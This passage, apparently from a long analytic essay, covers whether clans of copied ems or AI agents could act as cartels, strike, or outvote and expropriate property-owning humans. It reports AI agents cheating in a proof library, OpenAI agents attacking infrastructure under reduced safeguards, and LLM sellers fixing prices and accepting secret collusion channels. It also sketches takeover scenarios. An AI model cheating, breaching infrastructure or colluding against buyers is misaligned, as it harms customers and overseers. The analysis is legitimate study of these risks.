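None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was watching the complaints channel at the time, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish whoever had submitted it. Cheats also did better, because a problem left the pool as soon as an agent appeared to solve it. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof only to lose the problem to a cheat. According to Clark, this led some agents to give in and cheat too.

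The same rule may help explain why so many agents protested here and so few did at OpenAI. The mathematicians' cheating took problems away from honest peers, whereas a trick that fooled OpenAI's scorer would have helped everyone on the board. The mathematicians also had an official place to complain, although nobody was reading the complaints. But the two companies' models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

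### Whose rules they enforced

The OpenAI agents disciplined one another mostly for the group's benefit. They used vetoes to protect shared work and signatures to prove who had given an order, but neither helped establish whether the order was lawful. In the other experiments, some agents defended the rules humans had set, but they succeeded only when they acted early or had authority over the rest. Even if enough of a clan's lawyers were willing to oppose a fraud, they might fail because none of them could freeze the account.

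None of these agents had a brand, a trust premium or other earnings to lose, so the results do not test Hanson's prediction that clans would police themselves to protect their reputation. They do suggest that a clan with that motive could organise quickly, either to police itself or to hide its offences, since the OpenAI agents developed assignments, vetoes and proof of identity within five days.

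The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the tests. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The same model may therefore behave much better for customers than in its developer's tests.

OpenAI did have a reputation to protect, and it disciplined the whole clan. Most of the tens of thousands of agents it had launched for these tests never used the board, but by 25 July it had stopped every instance of the internal model and the models derived from it, and locked away the weights. In the reasoning that METR and Redwood Research published, no agent considers, before joining the attack, the risk that its fellow copies would be shut down too.

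## Could a clan bargain over pay as a cartel?

A clan could probably hold its members to a common fee better than most cartels can, but it would gain very little unless it supplied a large share of the workers in some trade. Hanson expected clans to negotiate pay as single units. How much that raises their pay depends mostly on how easily an employer can hire someone else.

### Why cartels break down

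In 2026 the company Andon Labs had three AI models run competing vending machines in a simulation. All three bought drinks at \$1.50 a bottle. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell for less than \$2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to \$2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

The economist George Stigler explained in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that cartels are fragile because their members have to agree on a price, notice when someone secretly undercuts it, and punish whoever did.

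A member of a cartel can have a strong incentive to undercut the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each pay 1 credit to produce a unit. If they compete, the price is about 1.33 credits and each earns 0.08 a period. Acting together as a monopolist would raises the price to 2.05 and each seller's earnings to 0.20. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, and the others' earnings fall to 0.08 each.

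If the others notice after one period and compete from then on, the cheat gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period. The cut is worthwhile only for a seller that values each period less than about 54% as much as the one before. A lawyer with years of work ahead of her would keep to the agreement, but a spur that ends tonight would not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with AI sellers. Two patient sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level without communicating. When one cared only about immediate profit, the figure fell to 10%.

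Being copies helps with each of Stigler's problems. Copies with the same information tend to think of the same number, so they may not need to discuss it. In Lee's experiment, every seller that ran on Gemini opened at 3.00 and every seller that ran on Claude opened at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. (They can also share a mistake. In 4 of the 20 markets where all the sellers ran on Gemini, the price stayed at 3.00, which was so high that they earned less than half of what competition would have given them.)

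A clan can detect cheating by sending a spur to read a member's accounts and report only whether she charged the agreed fee. It can punish her by barring her from using its name, or by keeping the pay it was holding for her retirement. An ordinary cartel can rarely inspect its members' private records or withhold their retirement pay.

### Limiting the number of copies

A clan that fixes its fee must also limit its numbers, because lawyers who can't find work at that fee will want to undercut it. Shulman pointed out that if an improved em reproduced as much as it could, it would drive its own wage down to subsistence and capture little of the improvement's value. Patents and copyrights might help, but people would have an unprecedented incentive to pirate the em, because labour would be a far larger part of business costs than any software is today. He thought a superorganism could manage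 without the courts, since its members would refrain from making too many copies.

Refraining takes much more loyalty than staying honest with clients. Suppose only one clan can do patent work, and each lawyer costs 10 credits a day to run. At a daily fee of 10 credits, clients hire a million of them. If a 1% rise in the fee reduces hiring by about 1.5% (an elasticity of demand of 1.5), the clan makes the most money by charging 30. Clients then hire only about 192,000 lawyers, but the clan earns 3.8 million credits a day above its running costs, compared with nothing at a fee of 10.

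Each of those lawyers could now start one more copy and keep the 20 credits a day that it earns above its running cost. The extra copy lowers the fee very slightly, which costs the other lawyers about 20 credits a day in total. In the earlier example, a little concern for the others was enough to stop the thief, because the clan stood to lose far more than she would gain. Here the lawyer's gain equals the others' loss, so she will refrain only if she values their money as much as her own.

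Let $P$ be the fee, $c$ the running cost, $\varepsilon$ the elasticity of demand and $v$ the weight that each lawyer gives to the others' money compared with hers. She will start another copy as long as

$$P - c > \frac{vP}{\varepsilon}$$

When $v$ is 1, the fee stays at 30. When $v$ is one half, the lawyers keep adding copies until the fee falls to 15. The clan still makes about 70% of the maximum profit, because more of its lawyers are working. When $v$ is a tenth, the fee falls to about 10.70.

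A clan of ordinary, somewhat selfish members would therefore have to control copying directly. It could ask the companies that rent out hardware to run only registered members, but those companies earn more by renting out more machines. It would also have to stop thieves from running stolen copies. A stolen copy that shared the clan's aims might refuse to work, unless the thief could frighten it into complying. With today's AI models, the developer decides how many copies to sell and at what price, so the limit on copies does not depend on their loyalty. A developer that releases its model's weights gives up that control.

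### How much could a clan charge?

Most clans would have rivals. The standard model for a market with several large sellers comes from the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who assumed that each seller chooses how much to supply and takes the others' supply as given. If a clan supplies $q$ out of a total of $Q$, its profit is $(P - c)q$. Supplying one more unit brings in the price $P$ but also lowers the price of everything else the clan sells, so profit is highest when

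$$P + q\,\frac{dP}{dQ} = c$$

Writing the clan's market share as $s = q/Q$ gives the markup, which is the gap between price and cost as a share of the price:

$$\frac{P - c}{P} = \frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

With an elasticity of 1.5, the results are:

| The clan's share of the trade | Markup | Fee above running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one of 1,000 equal clans) | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 3% | 2% | 2% |
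| 15% | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 100% | 67% | 200% |

If 1,000 equal clans compete for the same jobs, a clan whose members act in perfect unity can raise its pay by less than 0.1%. A lawyer who costs 10 credits a day would earn about 0.007 credits more. But a clan with 30% of a specialised trade, such as patent law, could charge 12.50 credits for the same lawyer. If its members valued one another's money only half as much as their own, the markup would fall from 20% of the price to 10%.

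All sellers in Cournot's model charge the same price, so their shares can differ only if their costs differ. If the fee in a trade is 12.50, a clan with a 3% share has lawyers that cost 12.25 to run. The large clan is large because its lawyers cost less to run or are better, and it keeps that advantage as profit by supplying fewer lawyers than it could.

The model probably overstates the power of a clan whose rivals can copy themselves within an hour. If the next-best clan can do the same work for 11 credits and spare hardware is plentiful, the leading clan cannot charge more than about 11 without losing its clients. Cournot's assumption fits better when hardware is scarce and clans have to book it well ahead.

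### What gives a clan a large share

Training costs can keep rivals out of a small trade. Imagine a trade that employs 1,000 lawyers at 12.50 credits a day each, where a new clan would have to spend 100,000 credits to train its first lawyer. If the clan wins 100 posts and each lawyer costs 10 credits a day to run, it makes 250 credits a day and needs 400 days to recover the training cost, or longer if its arrival pushes the fee down. If training cost 1,000 credits, four days would be enough. We should therefore expect high fees to last in narrow trades that are hard to learn, but rarely in work like checking standard leases.

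A clan's bargaining power also depends on how hard it is for a client to switch. Hanson expects trust between firms and clans to encourage distinctive styles of work. A lawyer who has adapted to one company's habits is more useful there, but also harder to replace. He also expects the thousand most productive clans to know each other very well and to discriminate against less common ones. A better lawyer copied from an unknown original might then struggle to get her first client.

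*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that two AI models each won about 15% of the work in a simulated labour market. GPT-OSS-120B underbid aggressively, while Gemini-2.5 spent 13% of its rounds on training to build a reputation. In the table above, a 15% share allows a fee 11% above cost. But a clan that won its share by underbidding might lose it by charging more, so Gemini's approach looks better for a clan that wants to raise its fee later.

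So far, buyers of AI models seem quite willing to switch. By mid-August 2026, as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models, OpenAI had announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

### A strike by paused copies

Unlike a human striker, who still has to eat, an em can pause, and then her only expense is storage for her saved state. That storage must be cheap if ems can archive themselves as often as Hanson expects. If a lawyer earns 10.50 credits a day and costs 10 to run, her clan gives up only half a credit for each day she is paused, and she doesn't experience the wait. The clan could hold out for years, although its lawyers would lose touch with the law and their clients, and it would still owe rent on any hardware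 it had leased for a fixed term.

If another clan can fill the posts the same day, the employer does not have to wait out a strike. The strikers can therefore win a raise no larger than the cost of replacing them.

The company specialists from the earlier example produce 100 units of work a day as beginners and 153 after a year. If a replacement improves steadily, the employer loses an average of 26.5 units a day for a year, or nearly 9,700 units. At 10 credits per 100 units, that is about 970 credits per post. At an interest rate of 1% a month, the employer would do better to grant any permanent raise below 9.7 credits a month than to replace the specialist. That limit is about 3% of the cost of running a lawyer, and these specialists have the most bargaining power.

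Cheap storage also helps the employer, which could have a lawyer from another clan learn its business in advance, pause her, and copy her when a strike begins. One reserve lawyer is enough to replace a thousand strikers who all do the same work, but the employer needs a thousand reserves if each striker knows a different part of the business. A clan might still gain by striking the night before a trial, though its clients would probably prepare a reserve before the next trial.

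The employer might also hold saved states of the strikers from before the dispute. It could start copies from these and not tell them about the strike. If the copies found out, they would probably join, since they have the same character and grievances. A clan that wants to be able to strike therefore needs a contract that sets out who may start its members' saved states.

So far, AI agents have talked about unions more than they have acted like them. *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes 3,680 sessions in which Alex Imas, Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen varied the models' working conditions. In the harshest workload, the researchers rejected adequate work five or six times without useful feedback. This made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more favourable to labour unions, but not GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Attitudes shifted by an average of 2% to 5% of the scale, according to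 the researchers' own summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026). Pay and rude treatment made no big difference.

Some of the agents passed on their complaints in notes to their successors. One Gemini 3 Pro agent told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Fresh agents that read such notes changed their attitudes even when their own work was light. A clan could spread a grievance among its members in the same way. But the researchers measured what the agents wrote, and none of the reported results involved refusing to work. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) reproduces an exchange from a social network for AI agents in which one agent offers another the support of a "CAP Union" that demands the "Right to Idle and Token Parity". The exchange includes no bargaining with an employer.

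### Do AI sellers collude with their copies?

Some AI models keep prices high when they compete against copies of themselves, and others do not. Lee compared markets in which all four sellers ran the same model with markets that mixed models. The sellers used cheap models, could see the last 20 periods of prices and could not communicate. Lee told them to maximise their own long-run profit but did not tell them which models they faced. The table shows the share of a monopolist's extra profit that the sellers captured, averaged over 20 runs. Zero means they earned what competing sellers would earn.

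| The four sellers | Extra monopoly profit captured |
|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% |
| All Gemini | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 24% |
| All GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers did badly because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. Overall, sellers captured 40% in the uniform markets and 31% in the mixed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lee found only one mixed market, the one with one seller on each model, to be significantly less collusive than the average of its uniform counterparts, and that result weakens after a correction for the number of comparisons. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of sellers on the same model colluded no more than pairs on different models. So a seller's model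 seems to matter more than whether its rivals are copies.

A clan would have advantages that these sellers lacked, because its members could talk to each other and would know they were copies. Most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated fully once told in a prompt that the other player was identical. The high prices in Lee's markets did not depend on punishment. Once a market had settled, Claude and Gemini sellers cut their prices after only about a fifth of new undercuts, so a determined cheat could have done well.

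In the mixed markets, Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, but Claude and DeepSeek followed at a few cents less and earned more. A clan that limits its own numbers would have the same problem, since rival clans could take its clients while charging nearly the same fee.

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, adding sellers made collusion harder even when all of them ran the same model. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. A cartel of Hanson's thousand leading clans would be easier to organise than a cartel of the trillions of ems they contain. But if the clans were of equal size, 300 of them would have to stick to an agreement for it to cover 30% of all labour.

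Whether copies act as a cartel can depend on how their employer sets them up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high when competing against their own copies. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a range of prices to choose from, moved towards competitive prices.

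When agents can talk, many of them propose a cartel outright. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, one seller asked its rivals to accept a minimum price of \$70 "to protect profits". In other business simulations, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In five runs where those two models competed with GPT 5.5, only Fable proposed fixing prices. Opus accepted such proposals, and GPT 5.5 never did.

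Wording affects how often models agree to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret way to work with one other player and told them it was unfair to the rest. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused this offer, but it always accepted a secret communication channel when the offer left out "unfair" and similar language.

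Keeping such an agreement is harder than making it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rival vending machines across all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents on a cooperative task a secret channel. Most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude without being prompted to, but agents often planned to collude and then did not follow the plan. Ordinary cartels also struggle to make members keep their agreements, and this is the cartel problem that a clan's inspections and shared loyalties would help most to solve.

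### How buyers can defend themselves

Buyers can split their work between clans. If they keep every clan below 10% of a trade, the Cournot formula limits the fee to about 7% above cost, compared with 25% for a clan that has 30% of the trade. But if the second-best clan takes 10% longer over the same work, a company that gives it half the work pays about 5% more, while every other client also gets the lower fee. Many companies would therefore leave the splitting to others. A better private reason to use several clans is that a strike, or a flaw shared by all of one lawyer's copies, would then stop only part of a company's work.

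Buying from two suppliers might not be enough to prevent collusion, since the most collusive market Lee tested had two Geminis and two Claudes. Buyers could also stop clans from seeing one another's bids. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two sellers less information about past prices, the sellers could raise prices by only 7% instead of 22%. Buyers should also watch for clans that divide up the customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market without communicating, each specialising in different goods. If clans did the same, a company that asked several of them for bids might get only one serious offer.

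A clan with members inside a company could get round these precautions. If the head of the legal department is a copy of the lawyer, she may fill every vacancy with other copies and believe that their fee is fair. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he expected em firms to guard against clan nepotism because it might do even more harm than family nepotism, through inflexible hiring and a poor match of skills to jobs. He also thinks that nepotism could make professional experts less reliable, and that ems would depend on them less as a result.

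A company could have a member of an unrelated clan approve its legal contracts and hire its lawyers. Removing the candidates' names would not be enough to stop a copy from favouring her own clan, because she could recognise the way its members write. However, a manager from another clan would need more explanation, since copies understand each other quickly.

The company could also let the clan buy some of its shares. If a clan owns 40% of its employer and pools its dividends and wages, it bears 40% of the cost of its own raise. Owning shares would not restrain a clan whose workers kept their wages while other members collected the dividends.

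### One actor, a cartel or a union?

Under American competition law, a court would first have to decide whether a clan is one party or several. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and such an agreement requires two or more independent actors, as Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company cannot conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary, because the two have a single interest. A clan could argue that copies of one mind cannot conspire with each other either.

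The Court took a narrower view of what counts as a single business in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams licensed their trademarks through one jointly owned company, but the Court held that they were still separate businesses with separate interests. On that reasoning, whether a clan counts as one business would depend on whether its members have separate interests, not just on their common descent. Lease checkers who restart from one saved state every morning and put all their earnings into one fund look much like a parent and its subsidiary, while specialists with their own clients and savings look more like the football teams.

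A clan that counts as one actor may set its members' fees, as a law firm does. American law punishes companies for getting or keeping a monopoly by improper means, but generally not for charging a high price, so a clan with 30% of the patent law market could lawfully ask for 12.50. If one member committed a fraud, though, the clan would prefer a court to treat its million members as separate people.

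If the copies count as separate actors, agreeing on a common fee is price fixing, which can be a crime. Unions are exempt from that rule partly because, under section 6 of the Clayton Act (1914), the "labor of a human being" is not an article of commerce. An em might persuade a court that she is a human being under the Act, but that argument would be much harder to make for a trained AI model.

Even human workers don't always qualify for the labor exemption from antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Court treated their boycott as price fixing because they were independent professionals, not employees. A clan of copied lawyers who worked for many clients could easily lose for the same reason.

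Copies might also charge the same fee without an agreement that anyone could find. Hovenkamp notes that because the law requires an agreement, it has long been hard to act against small groups of sellers who keep prices high without communicating. An original could set her fee before she is copied, when she has nobody to conspire with, and a million copies would then charge it without communicating. Adam Cella, chief counsel to a congressional antitrust subcommittee, worried about algorithms that learn to collude without being designed to, and called this a "sticky situation" for the law, according to MLex (2026).

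The law is clearer when an AI openly offers to collude. In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann (2026) consider an AI that proposes collusion to a rival firm's pricing manager, who accepts. They argue that this satisfies the Sherman Act's requirements of agreement and intent, and could make both firms and the manager criminally liable. If a copy of the same AI replaced the manager, no human would have agreed to collude.

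A clan could help its employers form a cartel. For example, several shipping companies might each hire a copy of the same accountant to set their freight rates. According to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*, a US Justice Department official argued that rivals who all use one language model may have made an agreement if they know it will use their confidential data to set each other's prices. Ashley Walters, an assistant attorney general in Washington, DC, told MLex that an AI can act as the hub of such a conspiracy. The shipping companies' human shareholders would gain and their customers would pay more, but the accountants might not get a raise.

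## Could clans turn their power on humans who live from property?

Clans could raise their pay in a few trades and outvote human asset holders wherever every copy has a vote. Seizing human property would be riskier for them, because each clan also owns property that other clans could take. That risk protects humans only while clans believe that taking human property would make their own easier to take.

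### Pay, taxes and seizure

A pay rise comes out of the income of whoever owns the employer. Suppose firms spend 70 of every 100 credits they earn on wages and pass the other 30 to their owners. If all the workers won a 10% raise and prices stayed the same, the owners would get 23. But a single clan with 3% of the workers could raise its fee by about 2%, which would cost the owners only about 0.04 credits.

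The clan can threaten to stop work, or to work badly. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AIs will have the same reason to shirk as any other worker if their owners can take what they earn. Humans can hire another clan or offer this one a share of the profits. A clan can also hurt hardware owners by limiting its numbers to raise its fee, because it then rents fewer machines. The patent clan that tripled its fee ran about 192,000 lawyers instead of a million, so hardware owners would lose about four-fifths of its business.

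Clans need votes to win a tax or a limit on rents. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that if digital minds were an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them control over transfer payments and the system of property.

Even equal treatment could ruin humans. Suppose a government taxes property to give each of 10 billion humans just enough to live on, then splits the same money equally among those humans and a trillion ems. Each would get about 1% of what a human needs. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If all living costs had that ratio, an em would need less than 1% of what a human needs. Ems could live on the payment and spend the rest on making more copies, which would shrink the payment further.

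Clans might also vote to cap the rent on hardware, since Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling. The owners could respond by not building more machines, which would quickly cause a shortage in an economy that doubles every few weeks. But this threat weakens as clans come to own more of the hardware.

A clan needs force to seize property, or control of the people who keep the property registers and enforce the law. Threatening to kill its members might not deter it. Shulman imagined a war in which retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Individuals who cared about their own survival would dread this, but a superorganism could replace its losses by running new copies on captured hardware. A human government would have to threaten the hardware or the clan's goals instead.

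Humans who live from property have little work to withhold. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, it seems at first that a powerful AI would take a human's property whenever its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the human could produce with it. But property owners could pay for protection. In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that older generations could contract to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. A clan with such a contract would want its human clients to keep their property so that they could keep paying.

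### How many clans make a majority?

Clans make it much easier to organise a majority, because a clan's leaders can bargain for all its members. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes Hanson's clans as possibly having billions or even trillions of members each. If there were 1,000 clans of a billion members each, and each clan acted as a unit, a majority would require agreement among 501 clans instead of more than 500 billion separate workers.

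Clans probably wouldn't all be the same size. Suppose that their sizes are proportional to 1/rank, so that the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. The clan at rank $r$ then supplies this share of all labour:

$$\frac{1/r}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000}} \approx \frac{1}{7.49\,r}$$

The largest clan supplies 13.4%, and the largest 24 together supply 50.4%. Their leaders could meet around one table.

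However, members do not always follow their leaders. If a tenth of each clan's members voted with the humans, the coalition would need 36 clans instead of 24. Company specialists with their own savings might be among the first to do so. If a change to property rights required two-thirds of all votes, 83 clans would have to agree, even if every member voted with its clan.

### Why clans might leave human property alone

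Hanson writes in his book of robots dominating the world. Caplan replied on Econlib that, on Hanson's own account, ems would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. Humans would do little of the work but would be very rich and "ultimately in charge". Caplan argued that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of today's financial assets and housing.

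The comparison leaves out the police and the courts. Workers who tried to keep a factory for themselves today would face officers and judges who do not work for them, but in an em economy copies would do those jobs too. Hanson also pointed out to a reader of Caplan's post that stockholders have little control over public companies today.

Hanson's own case for safety rests on his argument, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that ems would need property rights to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them. Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values* compares the humans' position to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with few skills mostly cares whether the inhabitants respect property. Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that if property rights hold, modest savings today could support many descendants.

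Even a clan with no savings has something to protect. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that a group of copies may depend for income on the intellectual property it embodies, and that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. A clan about to go out of business has less to lose. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*, summarises an early post in which Shulman warned that ems who lose their hardware to better models could be very dangerous to humans. Hanson expects that retired ems could be run very slowly at low cost, so paying for obsolete clans to retire might be a good investment for human owners.

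A clan's rivals may defend a human's property out of self-interest. Suppose a retired human rents a data centre to a clan of accountants, which stops paying her. If hardware rent is half of the clan's running costs, it can charge half as much as its competitors. Competitors already earning subsistence wages could not survive at that price, so they have a strong reason to help her win in court. She could also sell one of them her claim to the unpaid rent, and the accountants would then owe it to another clan.

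Clans have another reason for restraint if coalitions change easily. Suppose three equal blocs of clans could divide all property by majority vote. Two blocs could take everything from the third, but the third could then offer one of the winners a better deal. No bloc could count on keeping its winnings, so all three might prefer a rule that protected everyone's property.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes a similar argument about Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly \$1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't partly because they feel affection for Alaskans, but mainly because taking it would destroy trust in property everywhere. He points to the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated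 from these policies within a few years.

A clan can compare the gain from seizure with that danger. Suppose humans own a share $h$ of all wealth, and the clans in the coalition own half of the rest. If they take everything the humans have, their wealth rises from $(1-h)/2$ to $(1+h)/2$. But if the seizure also destroys a fraction $d$ of what they then own, they come out ahead only if

$$d < \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

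If humans own 1% of all wealth, a loss of 2% is enough to make seizure a mistake. If they own 10%, it takes a loss of about 18%, and if they own half, about 67%. By this measure, human property is most tempting at the start of the em era, when humans own most of the world. Their protection as customers, by contrast, weakens as their share shrinks. The early years may be safer than the formula suggests, because humans would probably also control more of the hardware and the police then.

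### Could clans take from humans alone?

The case for safety depends on the assumption that seizing human property would threaten clans too. But suppose the 24 largest clans took property only from biological humans, not from ems. If everyone trusted them to stop there, $d$ would be close to zero, and the clans would gain by taking even 1% of the world's wealth.

Assadi thinks this is unlikely. He sees no reason why the world should divide into AIs and humans rather than into coalitions that include both. He adds that most possible divisions do not lead to war.

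But his own historical examples show that a society can respect property among its members for generations while denying it to outsiders. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States took the land of the Cherokees, who had treaties with the federal government and had taken up modern farming. Assadi considers this a serious mistake, because other tribes then found American offers harder to trust, and the wars with them got worse. But those harms arose in dealings with other tribes, and white settlers could still buy and sell land among themselves with reasonable confidence. In the same period, American law protected white owners' property while allowing them to own Black people.

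Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which total expropriation benefited those who did it. British colonists there wiped out or removed an isolated people who had no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if a sharply separate and extremely powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI gradually joined organisations alongside humans. The history supports that conclusion better than it supports the broader claim that any seizure endangers all property.

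Hanson expects ems to be able to verify who they are dealing with, so they could easily tell humans from ems. Separating human property from em property would be harder. One investment fund might hold the savings of both humans and retired ems. A clan might have lent a human the money to build her data centre, and would lose the loan if another clan seized the building. Humans who expected a seizure could sell their property to clans beforehand. The coalition could cancel those sales, but would then be taking property that clans had paid for.

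A tax might avoid these problems without mentioning humans. Suppose a city taxes every plot of land according to what it could earn as the site of a data centre. The clans already use their land for data centres and can pay. A retired human with an income of 600 credits a month, whose plot could earn 1,000, has to sell her house. The law treats everyone alike, so clans need not fear it as a precedent. Hanson expects humans to live far from the em cities, where the tax would be low at first, but it would rise as the cities grew. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that humans with some investments should do well if others do not steal too much of their property or get it from them by artful manoeuvres. Manoeuvres such as this tax seem more likely than theft.

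Ems also think so fast that humans would have to survive many generations of em politics. Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and calculated a risk of about 40% per human year, which implies about 100 generations a year. At that rate, humans would have a 0.6% chance of keeping their property for ten years. For them to have a 90% chance of keeping it for thirty years, the risk per generation would have to be about 1 in 29,000.

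The 0.5% figure was only an illustration, and Caplan himself expected employers to choose ems so docile that they would pose no serious threat. The risks may not be independent either, since a law that has lasted for a thousand generations may be hard to overturn. But Bostrom and Shulman share the worry that if wars and expropriations continued at their historical rate on a digital timescale, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them.

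Retired ems would be natural allies of humans who live from property, because they also depend on savings. They would oppose any rule that took property from those who no longer work, though they might accept one that applied only to biological humans. Retired ems who run slowly to save money would, like humans, live through many generations of faster ems, and Hanson expects instability in em civilisation to limit how long these slow retirees survive.

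Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement, could make institutions extremely stable. Exact copies of a mind committed to minority rights could guard human property for thousands of em generations. Such bots could also make a coalition against humans last just as long, by enforcing the clans' promise not to rob each other. Humans would also struggle to spot a back door in a bot that a cleverer party had helped to build. Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less sophisticated side design the bot and the other side inspect it, which works only if humans can build a capable enough bot.

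With today's AI models, the argument from mutual need hardly applies, because they own nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. Assadi wants similar rights, but he notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour. His own argument is meant to hold even when human labour is worthless, so it fits humans who live from property better. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI labs, according to Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.)

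### When would a clan's demand be just?

Some demands that cost human owners money would be fair. Suppose investors pay the lawyer a large sum before she is copied. In return, she agrees that every copy will hand over half of what it earns above its running costs. She retires on the money, and a million copies do the work. Each copy remembers signing the agreement, but none received any of the money.

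Hanson thinks it is an advantage that ems can agree to such terms in advance. If the lawyer expected to become one of the copies, she had good reason to bargain hard for them. But a reader of *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that people who do not identify with their copies might agree to be copied with almost no assurances about how the copies will live. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that consent is enough when someone has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

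*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* proposes a "Difference Test", under which anyone who gives one kind of being less moral consideration than another must point to a relevant difference between them. A copy of the lawyer has the same mind as she does, so having come from a scanner would not be a relevant difference. Shulman and Bostrom similarly propose that two beings with the same functioning and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist.

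A copy differs from a child whose parents sign away its wages, because the copy remembers understanding the terms and choosing them. That seems a good reason to hold the copy to a reasonable bargain, but not to any bargain. A court could cap the debts from such bargains or cancel them after some years, as bankruptcy courts do for humans. The clan would be right to demand this relief, though the investors would lose part of their return. But the clan's grievance is against those investors, so it would not justify taking the house of a human who had no part in the deal.

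Claims of need are harder to limit. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that could live for a long time, but will soon end unless someone pays for it, may have an especially strong claim to help. If every such claim created a duty to pay, a clan could increase what others owed it by making more copies. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to support each child. A similar rule could be fair to ems if this one would be fair to humans.

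They also propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. How good this is for humans depends on growth. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson assumes, the human share would be as large as the whole starting economy after just over 13 months. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. At that doubled rate, the human share would take about a century to grow that large.

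Humans might secure such a deal by designing digital minds that want to keep it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. A clan designed never to object to its terms might be safe for human owners and still be mistreated.

### Voting rules, size limits and mixed teams

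Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate their production. The choice of voting rule matters greatly to humans. The table assumes 10 billion humans and a trillion ems in 1,000 clans, all running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical.

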